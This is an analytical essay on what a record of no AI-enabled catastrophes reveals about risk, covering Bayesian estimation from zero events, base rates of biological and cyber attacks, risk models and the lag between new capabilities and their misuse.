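Anyone who takes the rule of three to mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/T$ is assuming the flat prior. Under that prior, before looking at the data, a rate between 100 and 101 biological attacks a year is as likely as a rate between 0 and 1.

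Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that analysts should include what they already know in their estimates. They return to an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on X-rays, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent, although nobody has reason to think the new agent is that much worse.

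Winkler and colleagues instead start with an expected risk of 0.15%, the same as for the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate of the risk falls to 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. When they keep the same starting expectation but vary their confidence in it, the upper limit never exceeds 0.4%.

The rule of three ignores useful knowledge. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug regulation. When a side effect turns up only after a drug goes on sale, regulators advise companies to estimate its frequency by applying the rule of three to the earlier trials. This can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

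But an informative prior can also affect the estimate more than its user intended. In the contrast-agent example, the estimated risk falls from 0.15% to 0.022% after 167 patients have no reactions. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still have been a 78% chance of seeing no reactions. Such unsurprising data can lower the estimate sevenfold only because the prior already puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero. A prior with the same average but the weight of 5,000 earlier patients would lower the estimate only to about 0.145%. An analyst therefore has to report how much evidence the prior represents as well as its average.

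The same holds for attacks. Suppose someone's knowledge of history is equivalent to having observed one attack in fifty years, so that $a = 1$ and $b = 50$. After 1.5 quiet years, their estimate falls from 0.02 attacks a year to 0.0194. Someone who starts with the flat prior gets an estimate 34 times higher from the same record, entirely because the two people started with different beliefs.

Whether a high estimate of a danger is cautious depends on how people use it. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) calculates the chance that Smith's newborn daughter had a rare metabolic disorder after she tested positive for it. The disorder affects about 1 newborn in 250,000, and she was the first baby to test positive after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, but the test had not yet produced a false positive.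 Using the rule of three's upper limit for that rate gives a 1.7% chance that she had the disorder, while assuming a rate of zero gives 100%. A prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%, so the "conservative" upper limit would have led doctors to underestimate the chance that she was ill.

Something similar could happen with AI if a cautious official takes the rule of three's upper limit after four quiet years, 0.75 attacks a year, as the working estimate. The government then introduces a safety measure, and four more quiet years follow. If the measure did nothing and the rate really were 0.75, the chance of four quiet years would be only 5%, so the measure looks like a great success. With a working estimate of 0.02, the chance would be 92%, and the quiet years would be almost no evidence of whether the measure worked.

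### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who approve safety-critical systems have the same problem. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency may never have failed, and they have to decide how much evidence of reliability that record provides. Few people can honestly supply a complete prior distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state a partial belief they can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic result among all the complete priors compatible with it.

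Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the conservative method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the ordinary calculation, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death before an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Under the conservative method, the assessor must first state how confident they are, before any road test, that the car meets its engineering target, which in this example is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs only 69 million miles without a death to make the same claim, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

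When no failures have occurred, the most pessimistic prior places the favourable part of the assessor's belief exactly at the target, since that is the worst failure rate that still meets it. The rest of the belief goes just above the limit the assessor wants to rule out, because an unsafe car with that rate has the best chance of passing the test. The assessor then only has to compare these two rates.

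The example of 0.2 against 0.02 is therefore also a conservative Bayesian calculation. It applies to an assessor who is 50% sure that attacks happen no more than 0.02 times a year and wants to claim that the rate is below 0.2. After 1.5 years without an attack, this assessor can make the claim with 57% confidence, and reaching 95% would take about 16 years. An assessor who started at 90% would now be at 92% and would reach 95% after about four years. Neither could claim a rate below 0.02, however long they went without seeing an attack, because nothing in their starting belief supports it.

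For cars, the 90% can come from simulations, or from simple backup systems that engineers have checked separately. Terrorism has no engineered design to check, so the equivalent belief about attacks has to come from history and from tests of what AI models can do. A sceptic who reaches a reassuring answer this way may well be right, but most of the reassurance will have come from that evidence rather than from the absence of AI-enabled catastrophes.

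The most pessimistic prior also depends on the claim being assessed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with a partial belief. If the assessor with 50% confidence wants the chance of ten more years without an attack, the worst-case prior puts the unfavourable half of the belief at a rate of about 0.27 a year instead of 0.2. Much higher rates would have made the quiet period so far too unlikely, and lower rates would make the next ten years less dangerous. The result barely changes here (51% instead of 52%), but Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case for one claim to support another can produce unjustified optimism.

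### When events are not independent

All of these calculations treat each year, mile or test as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if an assessor slightly doubts this. Their model uses the overall probability $x$ that the software fails when called on and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure follows another. If $\lambda = x$, the trials are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes.

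In the extreme case, $\lambda = 1$, the first trial determines the outcome of all the others. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $1 - x$, however large $n$ is. Software that fails once in 10,000 uses on average would have a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so a longer test would add no evidence.

If the assessor sees a 5% chance that successive tests are positively correlated in this way, and another 5% chance that they are negatively correlated, the conservative confidence at first grows almost as it would with independent trials. Later it grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero, even though the software has never failed. The possibility of positive correlation causes this fall, while that of negative correlation makes no visible difference.

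A simplified version with attacks shows why. It starts with a 47.5% probability on a low rate of 0.02 attacks a year and 47.5% on a high rate of 0.2, with attacks independent in both cases. The remaining 5% is on a world where attacks are frequent in the long run but so tightly clustered that a quiet start makes further attacks very unlikely for a very long time. Confidence in the low rate rises to a peak of about 85% after 22 quiet years, because the high rate becomes increasingly implausible. It then falls to 56% after 100 quiet years and about 15% after 200, because such a long quiet period is unlikely even with one independent attack every fifty years on average, but is expected in the clustered world after a quiet start.

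The most pessimistic prior in Salako and Zhao's calculation changes with the length of the test, so their curve does not show how any one person's beliefs would change over time. The eventual fall in confidence also depends on the favourable hypothesis allowing some failures. They report preliminary results in which the cautious and ordinary calculations differ much less when the assessor gives some probability to the software being perfect. The fall is also a long way off, since nobody has a 100-year record of AI misuse. But a small doubt about independence already limits how confident anyone can become.

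There are good reasons to doubt that what happens in one period is independent of what happens in another. One successful attack could show others how to do it, and a group that succeeds once may try again. Quiet periods can also share a cause. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy to be representative, and tests whose checking procedure misses failures. If the same few obstacles have stopped every potential attacker since mid-2025, eighteen quiet months are closer to one observation than to eighteen independent ones.

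### A changing rate and an incomplete record

If the rate changes, a period without attacks limits only the total number that people should have expected over that period, so the current rate can be well above the average. Suppose the rate had doubled every six months since mid-2025, as models improved and more people learned to use them. The 95% upper limit on today's rate would then be about 4.7 attacks a year instead of 2.

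Zhao and colleagues examine a similar problem with cars. One version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support its safety claim. The company then updates the software and is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe. Under the conservative method, the new version must still drive about 19 million miles without a death. If the company is only 80% confident, the new version must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement is higher because the assessor had a strong separate belief that the old version met its engineering target, but has only the comparison with the old version to go on for the new one. A new AI model is usually more capable than the last, so the old model's record is even weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

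The record may also lack important detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that monitors a self-driving car and can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the log records that a mistake happened but not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. A record of "no catastrophe" leaves out detail in a similar way, since it covers both a year in which nobody tried to cause one and a year in which several groups tried and narrowly failed.

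People can only count the events they learn about. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which no resident of a city reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered truthfully, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% answered, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence of that. For medical trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For AI misuse, the length of the record is fairly clear, but nobody knows how many people have attempted it.

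## How many attacks should have been expected

The earlier comparison of 0.2 and 0.02 attacks a year used invented rates. A realistic estimate has to start from how often people carried out such attacks before AI could have helped them, and then account for how much AI might have changed that rate.

### The record before AI

Biological attacks have been very rare. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Five people died, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Olvera also mentions nonfatal incidents, including a Salmonella poisoning meant to influence a local election, a release of medflies against Californian crops and two attempts to send ricin in letters.

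Other people get different totals because they count different things. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history. Including attacks by governments makes the death toll much higher. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions that Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. Including chemical weapons adds the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But the total is zero if we count only epidemics that terrorists started on purpose, and most of the warnings are about deliberate epidemics.

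Cybercrime is at the opposite extreme. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, or more than 2,300 a day, and reported losses totaled $16.6 billion (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). A rise of a few percent would stand out from chance variation within weeks, although it would be harder to tell whether AI had caused it.

But very large cyberattacks are also rare. Suppose an attack on the scale of the 2017 NotPetya malware happens once every ten years on average. The chance of 1.5 years without one is then 86%. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would be 74%, and if AI had multiplied it by ten, 22%. The absence of such an attack is therefore moderate evidence against a tenfold rise (a likelihood ratio of nearly 4) and weak evidence against a doubling. The period of exposure to AI-enabled attacks may also have been shorter than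 1.5 years, since the first campaign in which AI reportedly did most of the hacking took place in September 2025.

### Why biological attacks are rare

Few people want to commit terrorism, and few of them have the biological expertise and resources to build a weapon that works.

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue that skill is a greater barrier to making biological weapons than materials are. Living organisms evolve and behave unpredictably, so people learn to work with them only through long trial and error. If these weapons were easy to make, more of the states and terrorist groups that tried would have got satisfactory results.

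Biological weapons are also poorly suited to most attackers' aims. As Olvera explains, attackers can't control when or where a virus spreads, and they can't vaccinate their own side without revealing the plan. For almost any practical purpose, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. Someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible may not mind a virus spreading out of control, but very few people seem to want that.

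How much AI matters depends on which of these reasons is the main one. If people are held back mainly by a lack of skill, an AI system that teaches the skill could remove the main obstacle. If attackers avoid biological weapons because other weapons are better, AI may change little, since it also helps with the other weapons. Olvera takes roughly this second view of current AI, but accepts that automated laboratories or more disgruntled people could change that. The historical record can't settle the question. Batalis points out that with so few cases, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is the barrier.

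Transformer treats the number of trained biologists as somewhat reassuring. The United States awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and more people have this expertise than 25 years ago, yet nobody has carried out a deadlier biological attack there than the anthrax letters. This is evidence against the view that trained biologists are often tempted to attack. But Righetti assumes that only about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs able to make a virus would attempt an attack in a given year. At that rate, 25 years of new American PhDs, at 10,000 a year, would produce about 0.9 attempts even if all of them had the skill. If a fifth of them had it, as Righetti assumes, they would produce about 0.2, and the chance of no attempts would be more than 80%. The lack of a deadlier attack is therefore little evidence against an estimate like his.

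### How many people could do it

Olvera reports two estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Matt Sharkey of the RAND Corporation started with about 100,000 people in academic biology (40,000 faculty members and 60,000 doctoral students). He kept those who had basic genetic-engineering skills and access to suitable equipment, and assumed that about a third of them could work out the method from published research. That left 6,000 to 10,000 people. Including the private sector could make the figure 1.5 to 3 times higher.

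Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including those in industry. He assumed that 10% knew how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, that one lab in ten had the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred had the unsupervised access needed for a project lasting hundreds of days. He multiplied these together to get 40 to 70 people.

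Most of the gap comes from the assumption about unsupervised access. Without it, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's academic estimate. According to Olvera, the two experts disagreed mainly about how hard it is to produce the live virus and whether colleagues would notice someone using a lab at night.

Both figures are rough estimates of how many people could carry out an attack, and hardly any of those people would want to. At Righetti's rate of 0.3 in a million a year, 10,000 capable people would make one attempt about every 330 years, and 70 people about every 48,000 years. On either estimate, an attempt by an American biologist in the past eighteen months was unlikely.

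The lower estimate sounds more reassuring about the present, but it is compatible with much larger uplift from AI. A system that enabled another 7,000 Americans would multiply the number of capable people by about a hundred if 70 are capable today, and would add less than a quarter if 30,000 already are. However, Montague's figure is low largely because few people can use a laboratory unobserved, and a chatbot can't give anyone a private laboratory.

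### Multiplying a small rate

One fatal attack in forty years is a rate of 0.025 a year. The Poisson formula gives the chance that 1.5 years would pass without a fatal attack if AI had multiplied that rate by various amounts:

| Effect of AI on the rate | Fatal attacks a year | Chance of none in 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.025 | 96% |
| Doubled | 0.05 | 93% |
| Ten times higher | 0.25 | 69% |
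| A hundred times higher | 2.5 | 2% |

The clean record is strong evidence against a hundredfold rise in fatal biological attacks, weak evidence against a tenfold rise (with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favour of no change), and almost no evidence against a doubling. A tenfold rise would usually still leave the record clean after eighteen months, though most people would regard it as a disaster.

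In one respect, the table overstates how strong the clean record is as evidence. It counts any fatal attack, and one that killed only a few people could have gone unnoticed more easily than a mass killing. Mass-casualty attacks have a lower starting rate, so years without one are even less informative.

The base rate is also very uncertain because it rests on one case. If the true rate were as low as one fatal attack in two hundred years, there would have been about an 18% chance of at least one attack in forty years. If that rate then rose tenfold, the chance of no fatal attack in 1.5 years would be 93%.

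### What the warnings predicted

Some of the best-known warnings about AI-enabled biological attacks included no prediction that one would happen by now. If they had, its absence would count heavily against the people who made them. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that if the potentially large number of malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". That prediction is conditional and has no date, so a few years without an attack can't refute it. This also makes it a poor forecast, since it's hard to see what evidence could refute it.

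The sceptical forecast has a similar problem. Lentzos and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that the AI of the time was unlikely to lead to more use of biological weapons in the next few years. So far they seem to have been right. But the people they were criticising could also have expected no increase in the first two years, so the forecast's success is very weak evidence for the sceptical view. Lentzos and colleagues themselves say that the rarity of attacks is no reason to ignore AI.

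Numerical forecasts are easier to compare with the record. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

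The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025.

At 0.3% a year, the chance of 1.5 years without such an epidemic is 99.6%, and at 1.5% a year it is 97.8%. The likelihood ratio between the two is

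$$e^{(0.015 - 0.003) \times 1.5} = e^{0.018} \approx 1.02.$$

Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower their probability for the higher one by less than half a percentage point. It would take about 250 years without an attack to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the lower rate. Even someone who accepted the worried experts' figure should not be surprised that there has been no attack.

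This doesn't make 1.5% correct. The experts were answering a hypothetical question about 2028, and many probably imagined that AI would also have advanced in other ways by the time it matched the virologists. Their answers may not apply to a world in which one model passed the test years early. The answers also depended on defences. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

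In a later experiment, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. Some could use a mid-2025 language model, while the rest had only the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with the forecasters' predictions. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete three core tasks. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%. After seeing them, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028. This one trial gives a sceptic much stronger evidence than eighteen months without an epidemic, because it directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work.

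### How risk models set their baselines

Researchers who want to estimate the risk without waiting for attacks usually break an attack into parts and estimate each one. Righetti does this for "lone wolf" epidemics, in which one to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model is

$$A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D = \text{expected deaths per year}.$$

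Here $A$ is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, $L$ is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who would succeed despite practical obstacles and police. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year, $E$ is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates that, without AI help, about 89,000 people worldwide could engineer a virus and the chance of a lone-wolf epidemic is 0.15% a year. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the annual probability rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0%. Most of the additional people lack a biology PhD, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try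 than the biologists.

These estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI help, so the two overlap. Even at 13% a year, the chance of going 1.5 years without an epidemic would be about 82%.

Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians, 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. The survey by Williams and colleagues also points to a low risk, which AI could multiply several times, but it isn't independent confirmation because Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its data in his model.

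Righetti's baseline draws partly on history, such as case studies of how long terrorists persist with a plot, but he can't check the final 0.15% against a count of epidemics. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of recent biological attacks at least "sets an upper bound". That bound is loose. By the rule of three, forty years without a deliberate epidemic are consistent with a rate of up to 7.5% a year, which is fifty times Righetti's baseline and five times the survey's higher figure.

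Murray and colleagues recommend first estimating what the risk would be if little or no AI were used. Modellers draw on base rates, case studies and incident reports, and an expert in the field then checks the numbers. Murray and colleagues tested this check by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with a great deal of data.

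A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its baselines come from threat intelligence, case studies and expert review. In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time raised the expected damage. The report still advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

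In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to set thresholds for both kinds of misuse but succeeded only for cyberattacks. They start from a rough estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), which researchers can improve with surveys of victims, insurance claims and records of break-ins. Nearly three-quarters of the extra harm they attribute to AI comes from common crimes such as phishing and basic malware. Even the cyber model therefore mostly covers frequent, modest losses, and its data are of limited use for estimating the chance of another attack like NotPetya.

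For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical threshold. Their formula multiplies the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm done if it does. There have been essentially no sophisticated modern attacks, so nobody can observe any of the three or test experts' estimates of them against events.

The chance of success is especially hard to estimate. An attacker has to get through several stages, and the model multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. Even perfect help with an early stage barely raises the chance of success if a later stage is nearly impossible, while blocking one way through a stage barely lowers it if there are several others. Experts disagree about which description fits. Anterola and colleagues also found no test of AI models that covers every stage, is widely accepted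 by researchers and is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

They disagree with Righetti less than it seems, because their purposes differ. He wants an order-of-magnitude estimate to inform a decision, and gives a range spanning a factor of about a hundred. That range is useless for setting a threshold that an outside auditor could check, which is what they want.

### Rare attacks with very large death tolls

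Sceptics can also use the low base rate. If fatal biological attacks happen once every forty years and AI doubles the rate, they would happen once every twenty years. At five deaths per attack, the average would rise from one death every eight years to one every four. A modest increase in a low rate still leaves it low, and on these figures bioterrorism would hardly deserve a government's attention.

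The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that future attacks would be about as deadly as the anthrax letters. Suppose instead that, on average, an attack killing 10 people happens once in ten years, one killing 1,000 once in a hundred years, and one killing a million once in a thousand years. These attacks cause an average of 1, 10 and 1,000 deaths a year respectively, so the largest kind accounts for about 99% of the expected deaths. Yet the chance that it won't occur in any given forty years is 96%. Someone who estimated the average death toll from a typical forty-year record, with a few small attacks and perhaps one medium-sized one, would get a figure that was far too low.

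Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large events, though rare, are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. A standard example is the power law, in which the yearly number of attacks that kill at least $x$ people is

$$N(x) = Cx^{-a},$$

where $C$ sets the overall frequency and $a$ determines how quickly larger attacks become rarer. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), found a pattern of this kind in terrorist attacks around the world since 1968.

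Under a power law, whether the largest attacks cause most of the harm depends on $a$. Attacks that kill between 100 and 1,000 people cause $10^{1-a}$ times as many expected deaths as attacks that kill between 10 and 100, and the same ratio applies to each further tenfold step. If $a$ is 0.5, each step contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the one before, so the largest possible attacks cause most of the harm. If $a$ is 1.5, each step contributes about a third as many, so smaller attacks cause most of it. A short record is usually too limited to estimate $a$ well, because it lacks the large attacks that would help most.

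The main reason to expect the largest biological attacks to do more harm than the largest bombings is that disease can spread. Righetti estimates that a lone-wolf epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, based on research into natural pandemics. His baseline comes to about 2,000 expected deaths a year, almost all from epidemics of this kind, which have never happened. That is about 16,000 times the historical average of one death every eight years.

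Doubling that baseline would add another 2,000 expected deaths a year. So if his severity estimate is even roughly right, the added risk can be large even when the rate of attacks is low and the uplift is modest. In his scenario with AI help, the total rises to 14,000 expected deaths a year.

A sceptic can fairly reply that this severity is as hypothetical as the rest of the model. Righetti's 90% range for baseline deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year, and Olvera notes that weapons based on engineered pathogens remain unproven. The data needed to confirm a large estimate are missing, which is also why the absence of catastrophes can't refute one.

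The sceptic's better argument, made in Persuasion, is that uplift is roughly zero. The Active Site trial supports this for novices using models from mid-2025. It doesn't cover later models or people with laboratory training, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

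## The delay between a capability and its harmful use

The calculations so far start the clock when AI systems able to help with an attack became available, as though attackers could put them to use the same day. In practice there is a lag, the time between a capability becoming available and its first harmful use. It has several stages:

1. The capability exists, perhaps only inside one company.
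2. Would-be attackers gain access to it.
3. Somebody who wants to do harm learns what it can do.
4. They plan an attack.
5. They acquire the materials, equipment, money and people they need.
6. They attempt the attack.
7. An attempt succeeds.

The record stays clean until the last of these, however far attackers have got with the others.

AI can plausibly shorten the third and fourth stages for any kind of attack, because a chatbot can explain what is possible and help with planning. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most tests of AI models cover. AI can also shorten the fifth and sixth stages of a cyberattack, because nearly all the work is done on computers.

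AI does much less to speed up the physical work of a biological attack. Equipment has to arrive, organisms take time to grow, and people need hands-on practice. Some commercial "cloud labs" let customers direct laboratory robots remotely, but according to Transformer, many bioengineering tasks are still too complex to automate fully. An attack also requires a motive. A chatbot may encourage someone who is already violent, but nothing suggests that better models make many more people want to start an epidemic.

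Past plots stopped at different stages. *my best 11,600-word guess*, an essay on the history of biological weapons, describes two cases in which police caught plotters who had already made ricin: an American militia in the 1990s and an Islamic State sympathiser in Cologne in 2018. More technical knowledge would not have saved either plot. The Aum Shinrikyo cult got further in 1993, when it released anthrax in Tokyo but hurt nobody. The essay attributes that failure to gaps in the cult's expertise, so a knowledgeable AI assistant might have helped the cult.

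### Dynamite, ransomware and horsepox

*Attacking the Empire's Achilles Heels* (Schenk, 2010) dates Alfred Nobel's invention of dynamite to 1866. Dynamite, which he patented in 1867, made a powerful but dangerously unstable explosive safe enough to transport. Irish republicans known as Fenians bombed Clerkenwell Prison in London that same year, but Overland notes that they used gunpowder. They had the motive and were willing to use explosives, yet their dynamite campaign in British cities, described in The Irish Story's *‘One skilled scientist is worth an army’*, didn't begin until 1881.

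Russian revolutionaries were slightly quicker. In August 1879 the leaders of a group called the People's Will decided to kill Tsar Alexander II, and by November they had prepared bombs at three places along his railway route. The Tsar's route changed, so his train never passed the first bomb. The second failed to go off, and the third derailed a train carrying his servants. The group killed him in March 1881.

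The group decided to attack about twelve years after the patent. Its first attempts followed within three months, and it succeeded sixteen months later. So most of the delay came before the group started planning. Schenk thinks revolutionaries probably planned to blow up the Tsar's train as early as 1869 and missed him only because he changed his route. The evidence is thin, though, consisting of an anonymous letter, some suspicious connections and a sledgehammer that three suspects couldn't explain.

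Ordinary commerce seems to have ended the delay, together with a political movement that wanted dynamite as a weapon. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin examined 1,291 bombings in her book *Power to the People*, and the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to a review by Hammes (2020), *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. This is weaker evidence about access than it looks, because factories tend to be near mines and cities, where many of the bombers and their targets were too. Stubblefield (2026), in *Dynamite*, cites complaints from American dynamite companies in 1903 that anyone could walk in and buy a case. Know-how also spread, partly through published handbooks, according to work that Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Roundtable XII-14*.

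Someone in 1877 could have pointed out that revolutionaries had made little or no use of dynamite in the previous ten years. If there had been no dynamite attacks at all, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.3 a year. That limit would have been correct for that decade, but the rate then rose as anarchists carried out hundreds of bombings around the world.

As Hammes summarises Cronin's broader finding, insurgents have historically adapted technology that was already widespread rather than using cutting-edge technology, and they look for weapons that are accessible, cheap and simple to use. If that holds for AI, the lag should be measured from when a capability becomes an ordinary product, which may be well after a laboratory first demonstrates it. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, also separates open technological revolutions, which tinkerers drive,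 from closed ones that states control, such as nuclear weapons. Open-weight models clearly belong to the open kind, while a model that only selected testers can use is closer to the closed kind, at least until someone releases an equivalent.

Cronin's two main historical cases are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable, wondered why the book covers these and not others, though she calls this a quibble. The choice matters more for estimating a typical delay, because attackers adopted both weapons. The sample for such an estimate would also have to include technologies that alarmed people and then went unused.

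Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Experts who took early versions apart could often find the key inside. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how public-key encryption would prevent this. The malware would carry only the key for locking files, and the attacker would keep the one for unlocking them. Some criminals tried versions of this method in the 2000s, but it became a mass crime only with CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013 and infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

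The idea had been public for seventeen years, and the encryption was already available, but criminals also needed a way to reach huge numbers of victims and a way to collect money without being caught. By 2013 they had large networks of hijacked computers to spread the malware, and Bitcoin, which started in 2009, to take payments. Bitcoin can't be the whole explanation, though it often gets most of the credit, because CryptoLocker's victims could also pay with prepaid vouchers. The delay ended because of changes in the fifth stage, which someone watching only for advances in encryption would have missed.

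In 2017 news came out that scientists had built the horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA, which cost about $100,000. Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox. The work showed that a laboratory could recreate a virus of this family without a natural sample. No known attack has followed in the nine years since.

Several things may explain why no attack has followed. The horsepox scientists were experts with a proper laboratory, few people with those skills want to kill anyone, and some DNA suppliers check what customers order. But the absence of an attack may not need a special explanation. At the historical rate of one fatal biological attack in forty years, the chance of none in nine years is about 80%. If the horsepox work had doubled that rate, the chance would still be 64%. Calling these nine years a "delay" also assumes that an attack is coming, which may not be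 true.

### From evaluation to attack in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. They succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly.

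AISI also runs simulated attacks on company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so completing these simulations is still some way from taking over a real company's network. Even so, the models have improved a lot. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could "barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

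Attackers were using AI before these results came out. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage did so in September 2025, and that November the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations.

In May 2026, the same month as AISI's results, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that has no fix yet. Criminals had planned to use this one against many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. It did not identify the model but doubts that it was one of Google's.

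The use of AI agents also grew. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used a set of them to plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The article, published on 8 September, quotes Google as saying it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. That changed ten weeks later, on 16 November, when Google reported exploit_agent, the system that turns software updates into attacks without a human operator.

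The lag was a matter of months for some capabilities. For AI-assisted hacking with a human in charge, real use came before AISI's 2026 tests. Automated exploitation of newly patched flaws appeared about six months after the May results. But there is no public report of criminals using AI to take over a whole company network without human involvement, which is closer to what AISI simulated. That lag has not ended, unless someone has done this unnoticed.

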